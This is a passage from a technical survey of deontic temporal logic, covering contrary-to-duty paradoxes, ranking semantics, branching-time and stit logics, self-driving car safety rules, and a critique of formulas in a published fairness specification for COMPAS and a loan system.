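Adding dates does not resolve a conflict between duties that concern the same moment. In James Forrester's gentle murder paradox of 1984, killing is forbidden, but anyone who kills ought to kill gently. The formulas are O¬*kill* and *kill* → O*gentle*. If someone kills, O*gentle* follows. Killing gently is a way of killing, so O*gentle* implies O*kill*, which contradicts O¬*kill*. A lender would face the same problem if it forbade its system to use a protected attribute but required any use to be visibly marked. If the system used the attribute, the duty to mark that use would imply a duty to use the attribute.

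One response is to reject the inference from O*gentle* to O*kill*. Prakken and Sergot object that the general principle behind it is needed elsewhere, since someone who ought not to kill must be able to infer that she ought not to kill by strangling. Other logicians distinguish the circumstances in which a duty applies from the act it requires. Prakken and Sergot give a counterexample from the regulations for a holiday cottage, under which there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. Both the condition and the content of this second duty are states of affairs.

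They also reject the idea that the rule about white fences is an exception to the ban. If a further rule allows fences at cottages by the sea, an owner there who puts up a fence breaks no rule. An inland owner with a white fence obeys the rule about colour but still breaks the ban, and still owes any fine for it. Their 1996 paper, *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, concludes that logics of exceptions are inadequate for these cases because they cannot distinguish an overridden duty from a violated one.

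### Ranking the worlds that fall short

Standard deontic logic divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal, but interpreting "if you kill, kill gently" requires comparing non-ideal worlds. Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1974 based conditional obligation on a ranking of worlds. O(q | p), "q is obligatory given p", is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. An ordinary obligation Oq is O(q | ⊤), which is true when q holds in all the best worlds overall.

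Under another of the cottage regulations, there must be no dog. If there is no dog, there must be no warning sign, and if there is a dog, there must be a sign. Ranking worlds as Pigozzi and van der Torre do for Chisholm's pattern gives four grades.

| Rank | Dog | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 (worst) | yes | no |

The best world has no dog, so O¬*dog* is true. The better of the two worlds with a dog has a sign, so O(*sign* | *dog*) is true, and similarly O(¬*sign* | ¬*dog*) is true. All three remain true if there is actually a dog. In the gentle murder example, no killing ranks first, then gentle killing, then any other killing. More grades can cover duties that arise when the repair duty itself is breached, such as a rule that a fence that is not white must at least be black.

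In Prakken and Sergot's account, the conditional duty to put up a sign if there is a dog, O(*sign* | *dog*), becomes the unconditional duty O*sign* only if the dog's presence is settled, meaning that the owner can no longer remove the dog. The mere presence of a dog therefore creates no contradiction. While the owner can still remove the dog, her unconditional duty is to remove it. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer distinguish two kinds of conditional obligation in the literature and argue that each captures only part of what "ought" means.

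Rönnedal (2018), in *Temporal Alethic Dyadic Deontic Logic and the Contrary-to-Duty Obligation Paradox*, combines conditional obligation with time. In the promise example, both conditionals have the same form. On Monday, the woman is obliged not to apologise on Saturday given that she helps on Friday, and obliged to apologise on Saturday given that she does not help. A condition about the past or present counts as settled, so once she has failed to help on Friday, the duty to apologise becomes unconditional. This also requires the conditional duty to be in force on Friday, which does not follow from its being in force on Monday. In the bank example, the □ in front of the repair rule ensures this.

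Treating the present as settled also causes trouble in the dog example. In the Internet Encyclopedia's article, Rönnedal proves that the regulations and the dog's presence are inconsistent in many systems of this type. The dog is there now, so O*sign* follows, but O¬*dog* and O(¬*sign* | ¬*dog*) imply O¬*sign*. The contradiction arises even without the rules about signs. If the present is settled, every world that is still possible contains the dog, including the ideal ones, so O¬*dog* cannot be true. For the same reason, nobody in such a system can violate a duty about the present moment.

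Van Eck's models avoid this because the worlds that are still possible need to share only what happened before the present moment. O¬*kill* and *kill* can then be true together, but the duty to kill gently never becomes unconditional. The killing is not settled until after it happens, and by then whether it was gentle is settled too. Prakken and Sergot accept this result, since the conditional duty already specifies which killings are worse. A planning program would have to use O(*gentle* | *kill*) directly, because O*gentle* would never be on its list of current duties.

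A ranking can also hide a conflict between rules. Suppose the bank must never send an applicant's file outside the bank, but must send it to the regulator if the system has used a protected attribute. In the best worlds, the system uses no protected attribute and the file stays inside. In the best of the worlds where it has used one, the file goes to the regulator. The formulas O¬*use*, O¬*send* and O(*send* | *use*) would therefore pass a consistency check. The rules conflict only after a breach, when staff need to know what to do with the file.

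Prakken and Sergot make this criticism using regulations that forbid a sign but require one if there is a dog. They think the regulations are inconsistent on a natural reading as long as a dog is possible, because worlds that fall short should still resemble the ideal ones as much as they can. They suggest ranking worlds higher the more obligations they satisfy. Missing the party but paying the taxes would then be better than missing the party and not paying, so the duty to pay would still hold. But they conclude that standard models cannot fully capture this idea of resemblance.

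Logicians still disagree about how well rankings handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Van der Torre and Tan (1998), in *The Temporal Analysis of Chisholm's Paradox*, combine a ranking with a temporal logic. Won, in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, presents a new puzzle about these obligations for theories based on rankings. Saint Croix and Thomason argue that Chisholm's paradox has no single solution because it poses several problems.

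### Conflicts that the facts have decided

DeoTEL, the logic in which states contain obligations as facts, keeps a single kind of obligation and weakens axiom D instead. Soldà and colleagues allow O*p* and O¬*p* in the same state only if the state also contains *p* or its explicit negation, which means one of the two obligations is already violated. Otherwise the two obligations are inconsistent, as in standard deontic logic.

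Their version of the gentle murder has three rules, □O¬*kill*, □(*kill* → O*gentle*) and □(O*gentle* → O*kill*), and a killing at moment 1. The logic produces this run:

| Moment | Facts | Duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | O¬*kill* | neither fulfilled nor violated |
| 1 | *kill* | O¬*kill*, O*gentle*, O*kill* | O¬*kill* violated, O*kill* fulfilled, O*gentle* undecided |
| 2 onwards | none | O¬*kill* | neither fulfilled nor violated |

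At moment 1, killing is both obligatory and forbidden, but *kill* is among the facts, so the state is allowed. O*gentle* remains undecided because the run does not record how the killing was done. The prohibition stays in force, so DeoTEL does not treat the rule about gentle killing as an exception to it. A violation can also trigger further duties. In the quarantine example, anyone who breaks quarantine must then pay a fine by the end of the month.

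In this run, the killer fulfils a duty to kill, which is awkward. Soldà and colleagues want software to be able to count fulfilments, and it would count the killing as one. The duty to kill comes from the rule □(O*gentle* → O*kill*). In DeoTEL, O*gentle* does not imply O*kill* just because every gentle killing is a killing, so a drafter can leave this rule out. Without it, there is no conflict at moment 1, and the ordinary axiom D would have been enough.

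In this example, an agent that has not yet acted gets clear guidance, because the only duty in force is not to kill. It can also work out that not killing violates no duties, killing gently violates one, and killing in any other way violates two. DeoTEL identifies these violations, but the agent needs a separate rule for choosing the option with the fewest or least serious violations.

The guidance fails when the conflict exists before the choice. In the quarantine example, a person who is outside quarantine when her report is due has a duty to report and a duty not to. If the state does not yet include her decision, the rules have no model, so a program using them to choose an action at that moment has an inconsistent specification. Soldà and colleagues require explicit information on whether she reports. If the program adds only that she either reports or does not, it obtains one model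 for each choice. Each choice violates one of the two duties, and the logic does not favour either. The weakened axiom is therefore more useful to an auditor with a complete log than to a system that still has to decide.

A repair rule can lead to the same deadlock. In DeoTEL, O distributes over → and commutes with X, so the rule against reopening cases decided without the attribute, O(¬*use* → X¬*redo*), is equivalent to O¬*use* → XO¬*redo*. The condition O¬*use* means that using the attribute is forbidden, which is true whether or not the system obeys. After a decision that used the attribute, the bank would therefore have a duty to decide again and a duty not to. Writing ¬*use* → XO¬*redo* instead avoids this conflict, because the ban on a second decision then applies only if the first did not use the attribute.

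## Obligation in branching time: what is still possible and what the agent can choose

Chisholm's man has a duty to visit his neighbours as long as he can still catch a train. A single run does not include what he could still have done, so logics that use this information evaluate duties on a tree of possible futures.

Richmond Thomason gave an influential account of this kind in 1981. At each moment, some of the runs that pass through that moment count as ideal, and Oφ is true when φ is true on all the ideal runs. Aφ ("φ on all futures") means that φ is settled. If φ is settled, Oφ is true, because the ideal runs are among the possible ones. Axiom D then makes O¬φ false. So nobody can have a duty to change what is settled, and a duty to bring it about is trivial. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) excludes such trivial duties by defining a "deliberative"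 ought, which also requires that φ not be settled.

The account also yields a form of "ought implies can": if Oφ is true, φ is true on at least one possible future. This is a weak sense of "can", since reaching that future may take luck or other people's help.

### A duty that becomes impossible

Suppose the bank has only one paper copy of an appeal and must answer it by moment 2. On every ideal run from moment 0, the copy survives and the bank answers, so O◇*answer* is true at moment 0. If the copy is still safe at moment 1, the duty continues. If a fire has destroyed it by then, no possible future contains an answer, so O◇*answer* is false. The formula is also false if the bank has shredded the copy.

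Thomason's account therefore does not distinguish bad luck from the bank's own act. At moment 0 the usual formula for a violation, O◇*answer* ∧ ¬◇*answer*, is true on both runs, so the bank is counted as violating its duty even when the fire caused the failure. At moment 1 the duty no longer holds on either run, so the bank can escape it by shredding the appeal.

Some people would say that a bank that shreds an appeal still owes an answer. A drafter who agrees can record the duty as a fact of the state, as the statement *due* did in the hand-built repeater. The definition of *due* does not mention possible futures, so the statement stays true after the shredding. The drawback is that the bank then has a duty it can no longer fulfil, so a planning program would need some other instruction.

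### Obligation as truth on all lawful futures

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues adapt the branching-time logic CTL in *On the Logic of Normative Systems*. In their normative temporal logic, a normative system forbids some of the transitions between states. They replace A, "on all futures", with Oₙ, "on all futures that are lawful under system n", and E with Pₙ. Standard deontic logic could not accommodate the two regulators, one ordering the bank to keep an applicant's data and the other ordering it to delete them. Here each regulator's system has its own index, so O₁□*kept* and O₂◇¬*kept* can both be true.

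As in CTL, each temporal operator must come directly after a path quantifier, here O or P. The appeal rule, O□(*appeal* → (¬*closed* U *answer*)), breaks this restriction, but the drafter can fix this by putting another O in front of the until-formula. This does not change the meaning, because a lawful run followed by a lawful continuation is still a lawful run.

The same method fails for O◇□¬*use*, a duty to eventually stop using protected attributes permanently. Suppose the law permits the system to use an attribute once more, at any time. Every lawful run then contains at most one use, so O◇□¬*use* is true. But O◇O□¬*use* is false, because on the run where the system never uses the attribute again, at every moment it could still lawfully use it later.

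Ju and Grilletti (2017) point out a second limit in *A Dynamic Approach to Temporal Normative Logic*, which is that whether a transition is lawful cannot depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the bank has wrongly closed a file. It must reopen the file at the next moment, close it again at the following one, and then leave it closed. If the system has only two states, open and closed, the transition from closed to closed must be unlawful at first and lawful later, but each transition has only one label. The drafter can add a state that records the reopening. Ju and Grilletti instead use trees, in which every state has only one possible past.

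They also model commands, which mark a future state as bad if the agent can no longer lawfully obey from there. If someone orders the bank to answer by moment 2, the state after the shredding is bad even before the deadline arrives. A command with no deadline may create no duty, for the reason Broersen gave.

The weakness of their logic is that it gives the bank no guidance about repairing the damage after a breach. Every state that follows a bad state is also bad, so no lawful future remains. Every statement is then obligatory and nothing is permitted.

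### Duties that survive a failure

*Specifying Robustness* (McCabe-Dansted, French and colleagues, 2013) presents the logic RoCTL*, which handles the period after a breach better. RoCTL* adds two operators to the branching-time logic CTL*. Some transitions count as failures, and Oφ is true when φ is true on every failure-free path from the present state. Every state must have at least one such path, even a state that the system has just reached through a failure, so the system always has a way to continue without a further breach.

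Their example is a car that must avoid an obstacle. Veering right is better, but once the car has veered left, switching to the right could cause a collision. At moment 0, OX□*right* is true: the car ought to go right and keep right. If it goes left, XO□*left* is true, because it ought then to keep left. Both exchange laws therefore fail on this run, because the duty to keep right does not carry over to the next moment and the duty to keep left was not in force before. No-forgetting still holds whenever the next transition is not a failure, since adding that transition to the front of a failure-free path gives another failure-free path.

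The second operator, ▲ or "robustly", concerns additional failures. ▲φ is true on a path when φ is true on that path and on every path that leaves it at some step and has no failures after that step. That step may itself be a failure. *Sublogics of a Branching Time Logic of Robustness* gives the example O▲□(p → ◇q), which means that every request p is eventually followed by a grant q, even if one failure occurs. If p is an appeal, q is an answer, and losing a paper copy counts as a failure, this formula is false of a bank with only one copy. The bank can satisfy the formula by keeping a second copy and using it whenever the first is lost.

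McCabe-Dansted and colleagues write a variant of Chisholm's example as O◇*help* and O▲(¬◇*help* ↔ ◇*warn*). The second formula requires the man to warn his neighbours if and only if he will not help them, even if one failure occurs. Without ▲, the duty to warn them would be redundant, as it can be in standard deontic logic. The man never warns them on a failure-free path, so on a path with a failure he cannot warn them before the failure. This fits the example if the failure is missing the last train, after which he still has time to send a message.

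The bank's repair rule can be written without ▲, because the statement *use* already marks the failure. A□(*use* → OX*redo*) means that after any use, however many there have been, the bank ought to decide the case again at the next moment. ▲ is more useful when no statement in the specification marks the failures.

RoCTL* can express exactly what CTL* can, so engineers can translate its formulas and use existing software. However, each ▲ nested inside another may make the translation exponentially longer, and McCabe-Dansted and colleagues prove that no translation avoids this growth. The logic also counts failures regardless of who caused them, so the fire and the shredder could each count as one. In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge study a different kind of robustness, in which some agents do not comply.

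### What an agent sees to

Logics of agency, also called stit logics (from "seeing to it that"), add information about who brings something about. Dominance act utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Horty developed in 2001, combines one of these logics with a way of deriving duties from values.

At each moment, an agent α has a finite set of actions, which divide the runs through that moment into groups. Taking an action K ensures that the actual run will be one of those in K, and later choices, chance and other agents determine which one. The agents choose independently, so every combination of their actions is possible. The remaining definitions are:

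- **Agency:** α sees to it that φ, written [α]φ, if φ is true on every run in the action that α takes. It does so deliberately, written [α]ᵈφ, if φ is also not settled.
- **Dominance:** each run has a number as its value. Action K is at least as good as action L if, whatever the other agents do at that moment, every run that K leaves open is at least as valuable as every run that L leaves open. K dominates L if, in addition, L is not at least as good as K.
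- **Ought:** an action is optimal if no other action dominates it. O[α]φ, "α ought to see to it that φ", is true when φ is true on every run in every optimal action.

At least one action is always optimal, so O[α]φ implies that α can choose an action that guarantees φ. This sense of "can" is much stronger than Thomason's, because it does not depend on luck or other agents' actions.

The definitions separate the fire from the shredder. Let the bank choose at moment 0 whether to keep the appeal or shred it, with these values:

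| Action at moment 0 | What follows | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the copy | The bank answers | 3 |
| Keep the copy | The bank does not answer | 1 |
| Keep the copy | A fire destroys the copy | 1 |
| Shred the copy | No answer is possible | 0 |

Keeping the copy dominates shredding it, so the bank ought not to shred it. If the bank shreds the copy, it violates this duty when it acts. If it keeps the copy and a fire then breaks out, it has done everything it ought to have done. In both cases, the bank has no duty to answer at moment 1.

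However, O[bank]◇*answer* is false at moment 0 even if fires are impossible. Keeping the copy does not guarantee an answer, because the bank could still decide at moment 1 not to send one. The bank's only duty at moment 0 is to keep the copy, and its duty to answer arises at moment 1. In this logic, an agent's own later choices limit its present duties just as chance does. Pigozzi and van der Torre list procrastination among the challenges for stit theories, along with moral luck and actions with uncertain results.

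### Safety rules for self-driving cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, apply Horty's logic to driving. In one example, a car is behind a slower one and can either stay in its lane or pull out into the oncoming lane. Staying is more valuable, so the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, remaining in the oncoming lane leads to a collision, so it ought to return to its own lane within two steps. This second duty follows from the values, so it doesn't need a separate rule.

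The values also imply other duties, including some that nobody intended, because whatever is true on every run in every optimal action is obligatory. For example, if staying in lane happens to keep the motor's energy consumption within some limit, the car has a duty to stay within that limit.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main case study is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel's Mobileye division that is supposed to prevent all accidents if every car follows it. They expanded the study in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021). They formalise four of the six rules and consider the other two too vague.

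The first rule is not to hit another car from behind. The obvious formula is O[α]¬*crash*. If a crash is unavoidable, no action guarantees ¬*crash* and the formula is false. The 2020 paper describes this as an obligation that the car cannot meet, but the 2021 version correctly describes it as one that no longer holds. The alternative is O[α]¬[α]ᵈ*crash*, a duty not to bring about a crash deliberately. This formula is trivially true when the crash is unavoidable. It is also a weak requirement, because a car still complies if it brakes so late that only luck could prevent a crash, as long as one run without a crash remains possible.

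Another rule is that right of way "is given, not taken". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first try a duty not to proceed unless every other car gives way. They reject it because a car sliding on a wet road cannot help proceeding, and the duty then implies that it ought to see to it that every other car gives way, which is beyond its control. They replace the formula with O[α]□(¬*granted* → ¬*proceed*). But this has the same problem, because it implies that a car that cannot avoid proceeding ought to see to it that it is granted the right of way. A better formula would again forbid only deliberately taking the right of way.

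How the rule about changing lanes is formalised depends on its wording. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas state that a car *should not* wait forever for a perfect gap, and formalise this as an obligation. In 2021, they state that it *does not have to* wait, and formalise this as a permission. Both versions come from the same passage of the RSS proposal, which warns against drivers so cautious that they block traffic.

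Their most serious criticism concerns the principle that a car is responsible only for accidents in which it is involved itself. They take this to mean that the car may refrain from refraining from causing an accident between two others. In stit logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to acting:

[α]ᵈ¬[α]ᵈ¬[α]ᵈφ ↔ [α]ᵈφ

RSS would therefore allow a car to facilitate accidents between others. The conclusion is plausible, but the formula covers only accidents that the car's action makes certain. In one of the paper's examples, a car brakes repeatedly, the car behind it brakes, and a third car hits the second. The third driver might have stopped in time, so the first car did not see to it that the accident happened. A rule against facilitating accidents has to cover increases in risk, which this logic does not measure.

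### Which duties carry over

The values can also change what an agent ought to do after it misses an opportunity. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas examine two principles about this. The first is a version of no-forgetting:

O[α]Xφ → XO[α]φ

According to the second, if α ought to see to it that ◇φ, does not do so now, and will still be able to at the next moment, then it ought to do so at the next moment. Both principles fail, and a single model of the bank is enough to refute them:

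- At moment 0, the bank can answer an appeal at once (value 10) or wait.
- If it waits, it can answer late (value 2) or pass the appeal to an independent reviewer and never answer (value 5).

At moment 0 the bank ought to answer at once, so O[bank]X*answer* and O[bank]◇*answer* are both true. If it waits, it has not answered at moment 1, so O[bank]*answer* is false. It could still answer late, but the optimal action is to pass the appeal to a reviewer, so O[bank]◇*answer* is also false. This result is reasonable if a reviewer really is better than a late answer, but the logic does not prevent a designer from choosing such values by accident.

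The first principle becomes valid if α acts optimally at the present moment. The second becomes valid in this form: if α ought to see to it that ◇φ, φ is settled as false now, and α acts optimally, then at the next moment α ought to see to it that ◇φ. In both cases, though, the duty that carries over is trivial. An optimal action must already guarantee Xφ in the first case and ◇φ in the second, so at the next moment φ or ◇φ, respectively, is settled as true and α cannot break the duty.

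Another pattern of inference does not require the agent to behave optimally. Someone who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow, and does not go today, ought to go tomorrow. This holds only in models where every optimal action tomorrow guarantees the visit if it is still possible then, a condition that nearly assumes the conclusion. Broersen and Brunel made duties carry over in linear time by excluding ideal runs that no longer match the past. In Horty's logic, a duty that the agent can still break carries over only if the values the designer assigns make it do so.

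### Duties of a highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a model checker and applied it to a published controller that lets a car join and leave a highway. The model is a network of states with a weight on each transition, and the value of a run can be, for example, the lowest weight along it or a discounted sum. For each first action, the program calculates the highest and lowest values of the runs that can follow. It discards the dominated actions and checks whether all the remaining ones guarantee the formula. If they do, the car has a duty to make the formula true, though it may not fulfil that duty.

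In the original model, another driver could cause a collision in almost any state. The car therefore has no duty to avoid collisions forever, or even at the next step, unless it stays off the highway. It has no such duty even under the condition that no collision ever happens. The condition affects which actions count as optimal, but the duty holds only if those actions guarantee safety on all their runs, including runs that do not meet the condition. This differs from conditional obligation based on a ranking of worlds, where O(p | p) is true whenever p is possible.

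The negative result means that the car cannot guarantee safety alone. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe avoiding collisions as a task for the group of cars. An engineer who saw only the negative result might wrongly conclude that the car is permitted to collide with others.

The model checker finds that an ambulance with this controller is permitted to reach its exit within four steps. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain a permission as the ability to ensure an outcome without violating an obligation, but their definition only requires an optimal action that leaves open one run where that outcome happens. Traffic could therefore still block the ambulance.

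They then modified the model so that a collision happens only if the second driver is aggressive and the car refuses to yield. When yielding has a high weight, the car has a duty to avoid a collision at the next step. When the weights make refusing to yield optimal, the car loses this duty and gains permission to drive aggressively. In another version, weights that favour cautious cruising remove the ambulance's permission to leave early.

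These experiments cover one small controller with hand-picked weights, so they provide no evidence about real traffic. They do show that the duties depend directly on the weights. In this logic, a car that always maximises its value fulfils all its duties, however bad the values are. The check is therefore most useful for finding out which duties a set of weights gives the car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas extended it to learned policies in 2024.

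### Agency without numerical values

Other stit logics do not need numbers. *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* (Lorini, 2013) combines agency with operators for the past and future but has no operator for "ought". Rong and Ding report that Lorini expresses duties using atomic statements for violations, much as Anderson did. Van Berkel and Lyon add an "ought" for each agent and mark some choices at each moment as ideal, without explaining what makes them so. Rong and Ding's logic, from October 2025, likewise specifies which actions each agent may take at each moment, and adds the operators "next" and "until".

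| Logic | Operators for time | Source of duties | What the drafter gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horty's, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use it | those of CTL* | values of runs | control over each duty separately |
| Lorini | always and sometimes, in the past and future | violation statements | a built-in "ought", "next" and "until" |
| van Berkel and Lyon | the same as Lorini | ideal choices | "next" and "until" |
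| Rong and Ding | "next" and "until" | allowed actions | operators for the past |

Van Berkel and Lyon call their logic neutral because it is compatible with different theories of what makes a choice right. They prove that their models can be converted into models with values without changing which formulas are valid. They also warn that using only two values, such as 0 and 1, can cause problems once time is involved. One such problem arises if every run after a serious breach has the value 0, because then no action dominates any other and the agent has only trivial duties left.

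Van Berkel and Lyon's logic and Rong and Ding's logic both require that an agent have at least one acceptable choice at every moment, even after a breach. Neither logic links the acceptable choices at one moment to those at the next, so a duty to answer an appeal can disappear before the appeal is answered unless the drafter adds a formula that preserves it. Van Berkel and Lyon's logic also lacks "next" and "until", so a drafter cannot directly state that the answer is due at the next moment or before the file closes.

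Rong and Ding's logic can describe how agents change each other's duties. For example, if someone has offered to sell Ann a phone, she can accept, and then she ought to pay and the seller ought to hand over the phone. This is written E[Ann]X(O[Ann]*pay* ∧ O[seller]*deliver*), where E means "on some future". A similar formula could describe a regulator's power to order the bank to decide a case again. Rong and Ding acknowledge that E covers what an agent is physically able to do, not what it has the legal authority to do. A specification that needs this distinction must state separately who has the authority to impose each duty.

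## Reading a published specification for lending and criminal-risk systems

Priya and Rao applied deontic temporal logic to data from two decision systems. One is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the other decides loan applications. Their paper is good practice for reading specifications because nearly every formula has an English gloss beside it, and the two often differ.

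### The aim and the verdicts

Priya and Rao want to write principles such as fairness and explainability as formulas, so that software can test a whole system against them. They begin with axioms and theorems about AI systems in general, then list five properties for each of the two systems. They test these properties with Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a set of formulas true together. They count a property as met if Z3 returns "satisfiable", meaning such values exist, and as failed if it returns "unsatisfiable", meaning they do not.

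| | COMPAS | Verdict | Loan system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | It may assess people with prior offences | met | It must decide every application | met |
| (b) | It must assess people on non-sensitive features | failed | Approval requires a credit score or income above a threshold | met |
| (c) | It must not mislabel anyone a recidivist because of sensitive features | failed | Similar applicants must always get the same outcome | failed |
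| (d) | It must not label anyone without prior offences a recidivist | failed | It must not decide on the basis of sensitive attributes | failed |
| (e) | Anyone it labels a recidivist may appeal | met | Anyone it refuses may appeal | met |

A system has to meet all five properties to count as ethical, so neither system qualifies. Priya and Rao revised the paper in March 2026, and some of the formulas and the solver code differ between the versions.

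The general part relies on the premises that a biased system is not ethical (*biased* → ¬*ethical*), that a system is not biased until fairness mechanisms are in place (¬*biased* U *fair*), and that fairness in training does not necessarily carry over to deployment. The proofs also use the premise that a system that is not fair is biased (¬*fair* → *biased*).

### Fairness that comes and goes

One theorem is meant to exclude intermittent fairness. According to its gloss, an ethical system is either always fair, or fair for a time and later permanently fair. Priya and Rao add that the system has to repair any loss of fairness within a bounded time. The formula is:

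*ethical* → (□*fair* ∨ (◇*fair* ∧ □(¬*fair* U *fair*)))

Its last part, □(¬*fair* U *fair*), is equivalent to □◇*fair*. Suppose ◇*fair* is true at some moment, and take the earliest moment from then on at which the system is fair. The system is unfair at every moment in between, so ¬*fair* U *fair* is true. Conversely, a strong "until" is true only if its right-hand side becomes true, so ¬*fair* U *fair* implies ◇*fair*. The two formulas are therefore true at the same moments, so they remain equivalent with □ in front of each.

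The whole bracket reduces to □◇*fair*, because □◇*fair* implies ◇*fair*, and □*fair* implies □◇*fair*. A lender that is fair on even days and unfair on odd days satisfies it. So does a lender that is fair only on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, although its lapses grow longer without limit. The formula therefore permits repeated lapses and sets no time limit for repairing them.

The obvious correction is ◇□*fair*, which requires permanent fairness from some moment on. Readers can easily miss that it still allows any finite number of lapses before that moment. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well students and researchers understand linear temporal logic. A few of the students thought that "eventually always red" was true only if a red light stayed on from the first time it came on.

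Other mistakes were far more common. When participants translated English sentences into formulas, students got 47% wrong in each of two rounds, and a group of 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, got 28% wrong. The most frequent error was a missing or extra □. Mistakes of the kind in Priya and Rao's theorem therefore don't indicate unusual carelessness.

A drafter who wants to exclude flickering can write ¬*fair* U □*fair*, which makes fairness permanent from the first fair moment. To let the system start fair and lose its fairness once, the drafter can write *fair* U (¬*fair* U □*fair*). A time limit needs a separate clause, such as □(¬*fair* → (X*fair* ∨ XX*fair*)), which requires every lapse to end within two moments.

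### Duties written as facts

In the earlier version, the first fairness axiom gave AI systems an enduring obligation to be fair, in effect □O*fair*. The proof of the theorem about intermittent fairness moved from this axiom to □*fair*, and another proof moved from □O*fair* to □◇*fair* "by the semantics of deontic logic". Both steps infer that an obligation is fulfilled from the fact that it exists, which standard deontic logic does not allow.

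In the March 2026 version, none of the temporal axioms contains the obligation operator O, so they describe how systems behave. Their English glosses still contain "should" or "must", so a reader who reads only the glosses will mistake the axioms for norms.

Two of the premises, ¬*biased* U *fair* and ¬*fair* → *biased*, already imply that every system is fair at every moment. If a system were unfair at some moment, it would be biased then, by the second premise. But ¬*biased* U *fair* is true at a moment only if the system is either fair or not biased at that moment, so the first premise would be false. This argument doesn't rely on the system being ethical, so the theorem's restriction to ethical systems is unnecessary.

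Priya and Rao acknowledge that they model an idealised, compliant system. Read that way, the axioms do not apply to COMPAS, so its behaviour does not make them false. But an auditor then cannot combine the axioms with COMPAS's records to draw conclusions, because a single unfair decision would contradict the axioms.

The explanation of ¬*biased* U *fair* is also odd, since it forbids bias only until the mechanisms exist. Perhaps the intended rule is that nobody may deploy a system before its fairness mechanism is in place, which is O(¬*deployed* W *mechanism*). The weak "until" (W) is right because a system that is never deployed needs no mechanism.

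### "May fail" and "will fail"

The axiom about training has the gloss that fairness there does not necessarily transfer to deployment. Let *train* mean that the system is fair on the training data and *deploy* that it is fair in deployment. The revised formula is ¬□(*train* → *deploy*), which unfolds as follows:

1. ¬□(*train* → *deploy*) is equivalent to ◇¬(*train* → *deploy*), because something is not always true exactly when it is false at some time.
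2. ◇¬(*train* → *deploy*) is equivalent to ◇(*train* ∧ ¬*deploy*), because a conditional is false exactly when its condition is true and its consequent is false.

The formula therefore means that the system will, at some moment, be fair in training and unfair in deployment. Taken as an axiom, it implies this failure for every system, including one not yet deployed. If *deploy* just means that the running system is fair, the axiom also contradicts the premises that imply every system is fair.

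The earlier version negated a different conditional, □*train* → □*deploy*. This negation is equivalent to □*train* ∧ ◇¬*deploy*, which is stronger still because it requires every system to be fair in training at all times and unfair in deployment at least once.

The gloss concerns a possibility, so it needs branching time, where the formula is E◇(*train* ∧ ¬*deploy*). This means that on some future, the system is at some point unfair in deployment while it still passes on the training data. The formula is equivalent to ¬A□(*train* → *deploy*). A drafter who prefers linear time can leave the axiom out, because if no axiom allows a reader to infer *deploy* from *train*, the specification does not treat fairness in training as a guarantee of fairness in deployment.

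### Conditionals under P and O

The bans on using sensitive features have the form ¬P(a → b), where a means that the system considers sensitive features and b is a decision or label. Since "not permitted" means "obligatory that not", this is equivalent to O¬(a → b), which is equivalent to O(a ∧ ¬b) and implies Oa. A formula intended to stop COMPAS from labelling people by race would therefore require it to consider their race and not label them.

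The earlier version used a bar for these bans, as in ¬P(b | a), like the conditional obligations of Hansson and Lewis. But its grammar does not define the bar, and its solver code replaces the bar with an ordinary conditional. In the loan system's property (d), b is "approve or not approve", which is always true, so a → b is always true as well. With the ordinary conditional, the ban therefore makes a contradiction obligatory. Axiom D excludes this, so no system could meet the property, even one that had never stored anyone's sex or race.

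A ban on considering sensitive attributes can be written as □O¬*sens*. Banning decisions made *because of* them is harder to express, since it requires comparing cases and neither O nor □ means "because". Priya and Rao use counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017. Under that definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been equally likely had she belonged to another group. The formula in Priya and Rao's earlier version instead compares people who actually belong to different groups and share their other attributes. The two comparisons can give different results when group membership affects other attributes, such as income.

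Permissions have a similar problem. "It is permissible to assess people with prior offences" became P(*prior* → *assess*). A conditional is equivalent to ¬*prior* ∨ *assess*, and P distributes over "or", so the formula is equivalent to P¬*prior* ∨ P*assess*. It is true if the person has no prior offences in some ideal alternative, even if assessing her is forbidden. The formula that matches the English sentence is *prior* → P*assess*. The two formulas are equivalent if the ideal runs share the actual past, since her record is then the same in all of them, but Priya and Rao's models do not require this.

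The right to appeal in the loan system, P(*refuse* → *appeal*), has the same flaw. The formula is true for an applicant whom the bank refuses but would approve in an ideal run, even if the bank forbids all appeals. It therefore does not guarantee the right to the applicants who most need it.

Moving P next to *appeal* does not settle when the applicant may appeal. ◇P*appeal* allows the permission to come twenty years late, and P◇*appeal* allows a later rule to withdraw the permission before she appeals, so neither gives her a right she can use when she is refused. If she should be able to appeal from the refusal until a deadline, the formula is □(*refuse* → ((P*appeal*) W *deadline*)).

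### Empty duties and reversed conditions

Property (a) of the loan system is meant to require a decision for every applicant. Its formula contains O(*approve* ∨ ¬*approve*), but the content of this obligation is a tautology, so every system meets the property. A bank that never decides on an application satisfies ¬*approve*, just as a bank that refuses it does. The formula needs a separate statement *refuse* and a deadline.

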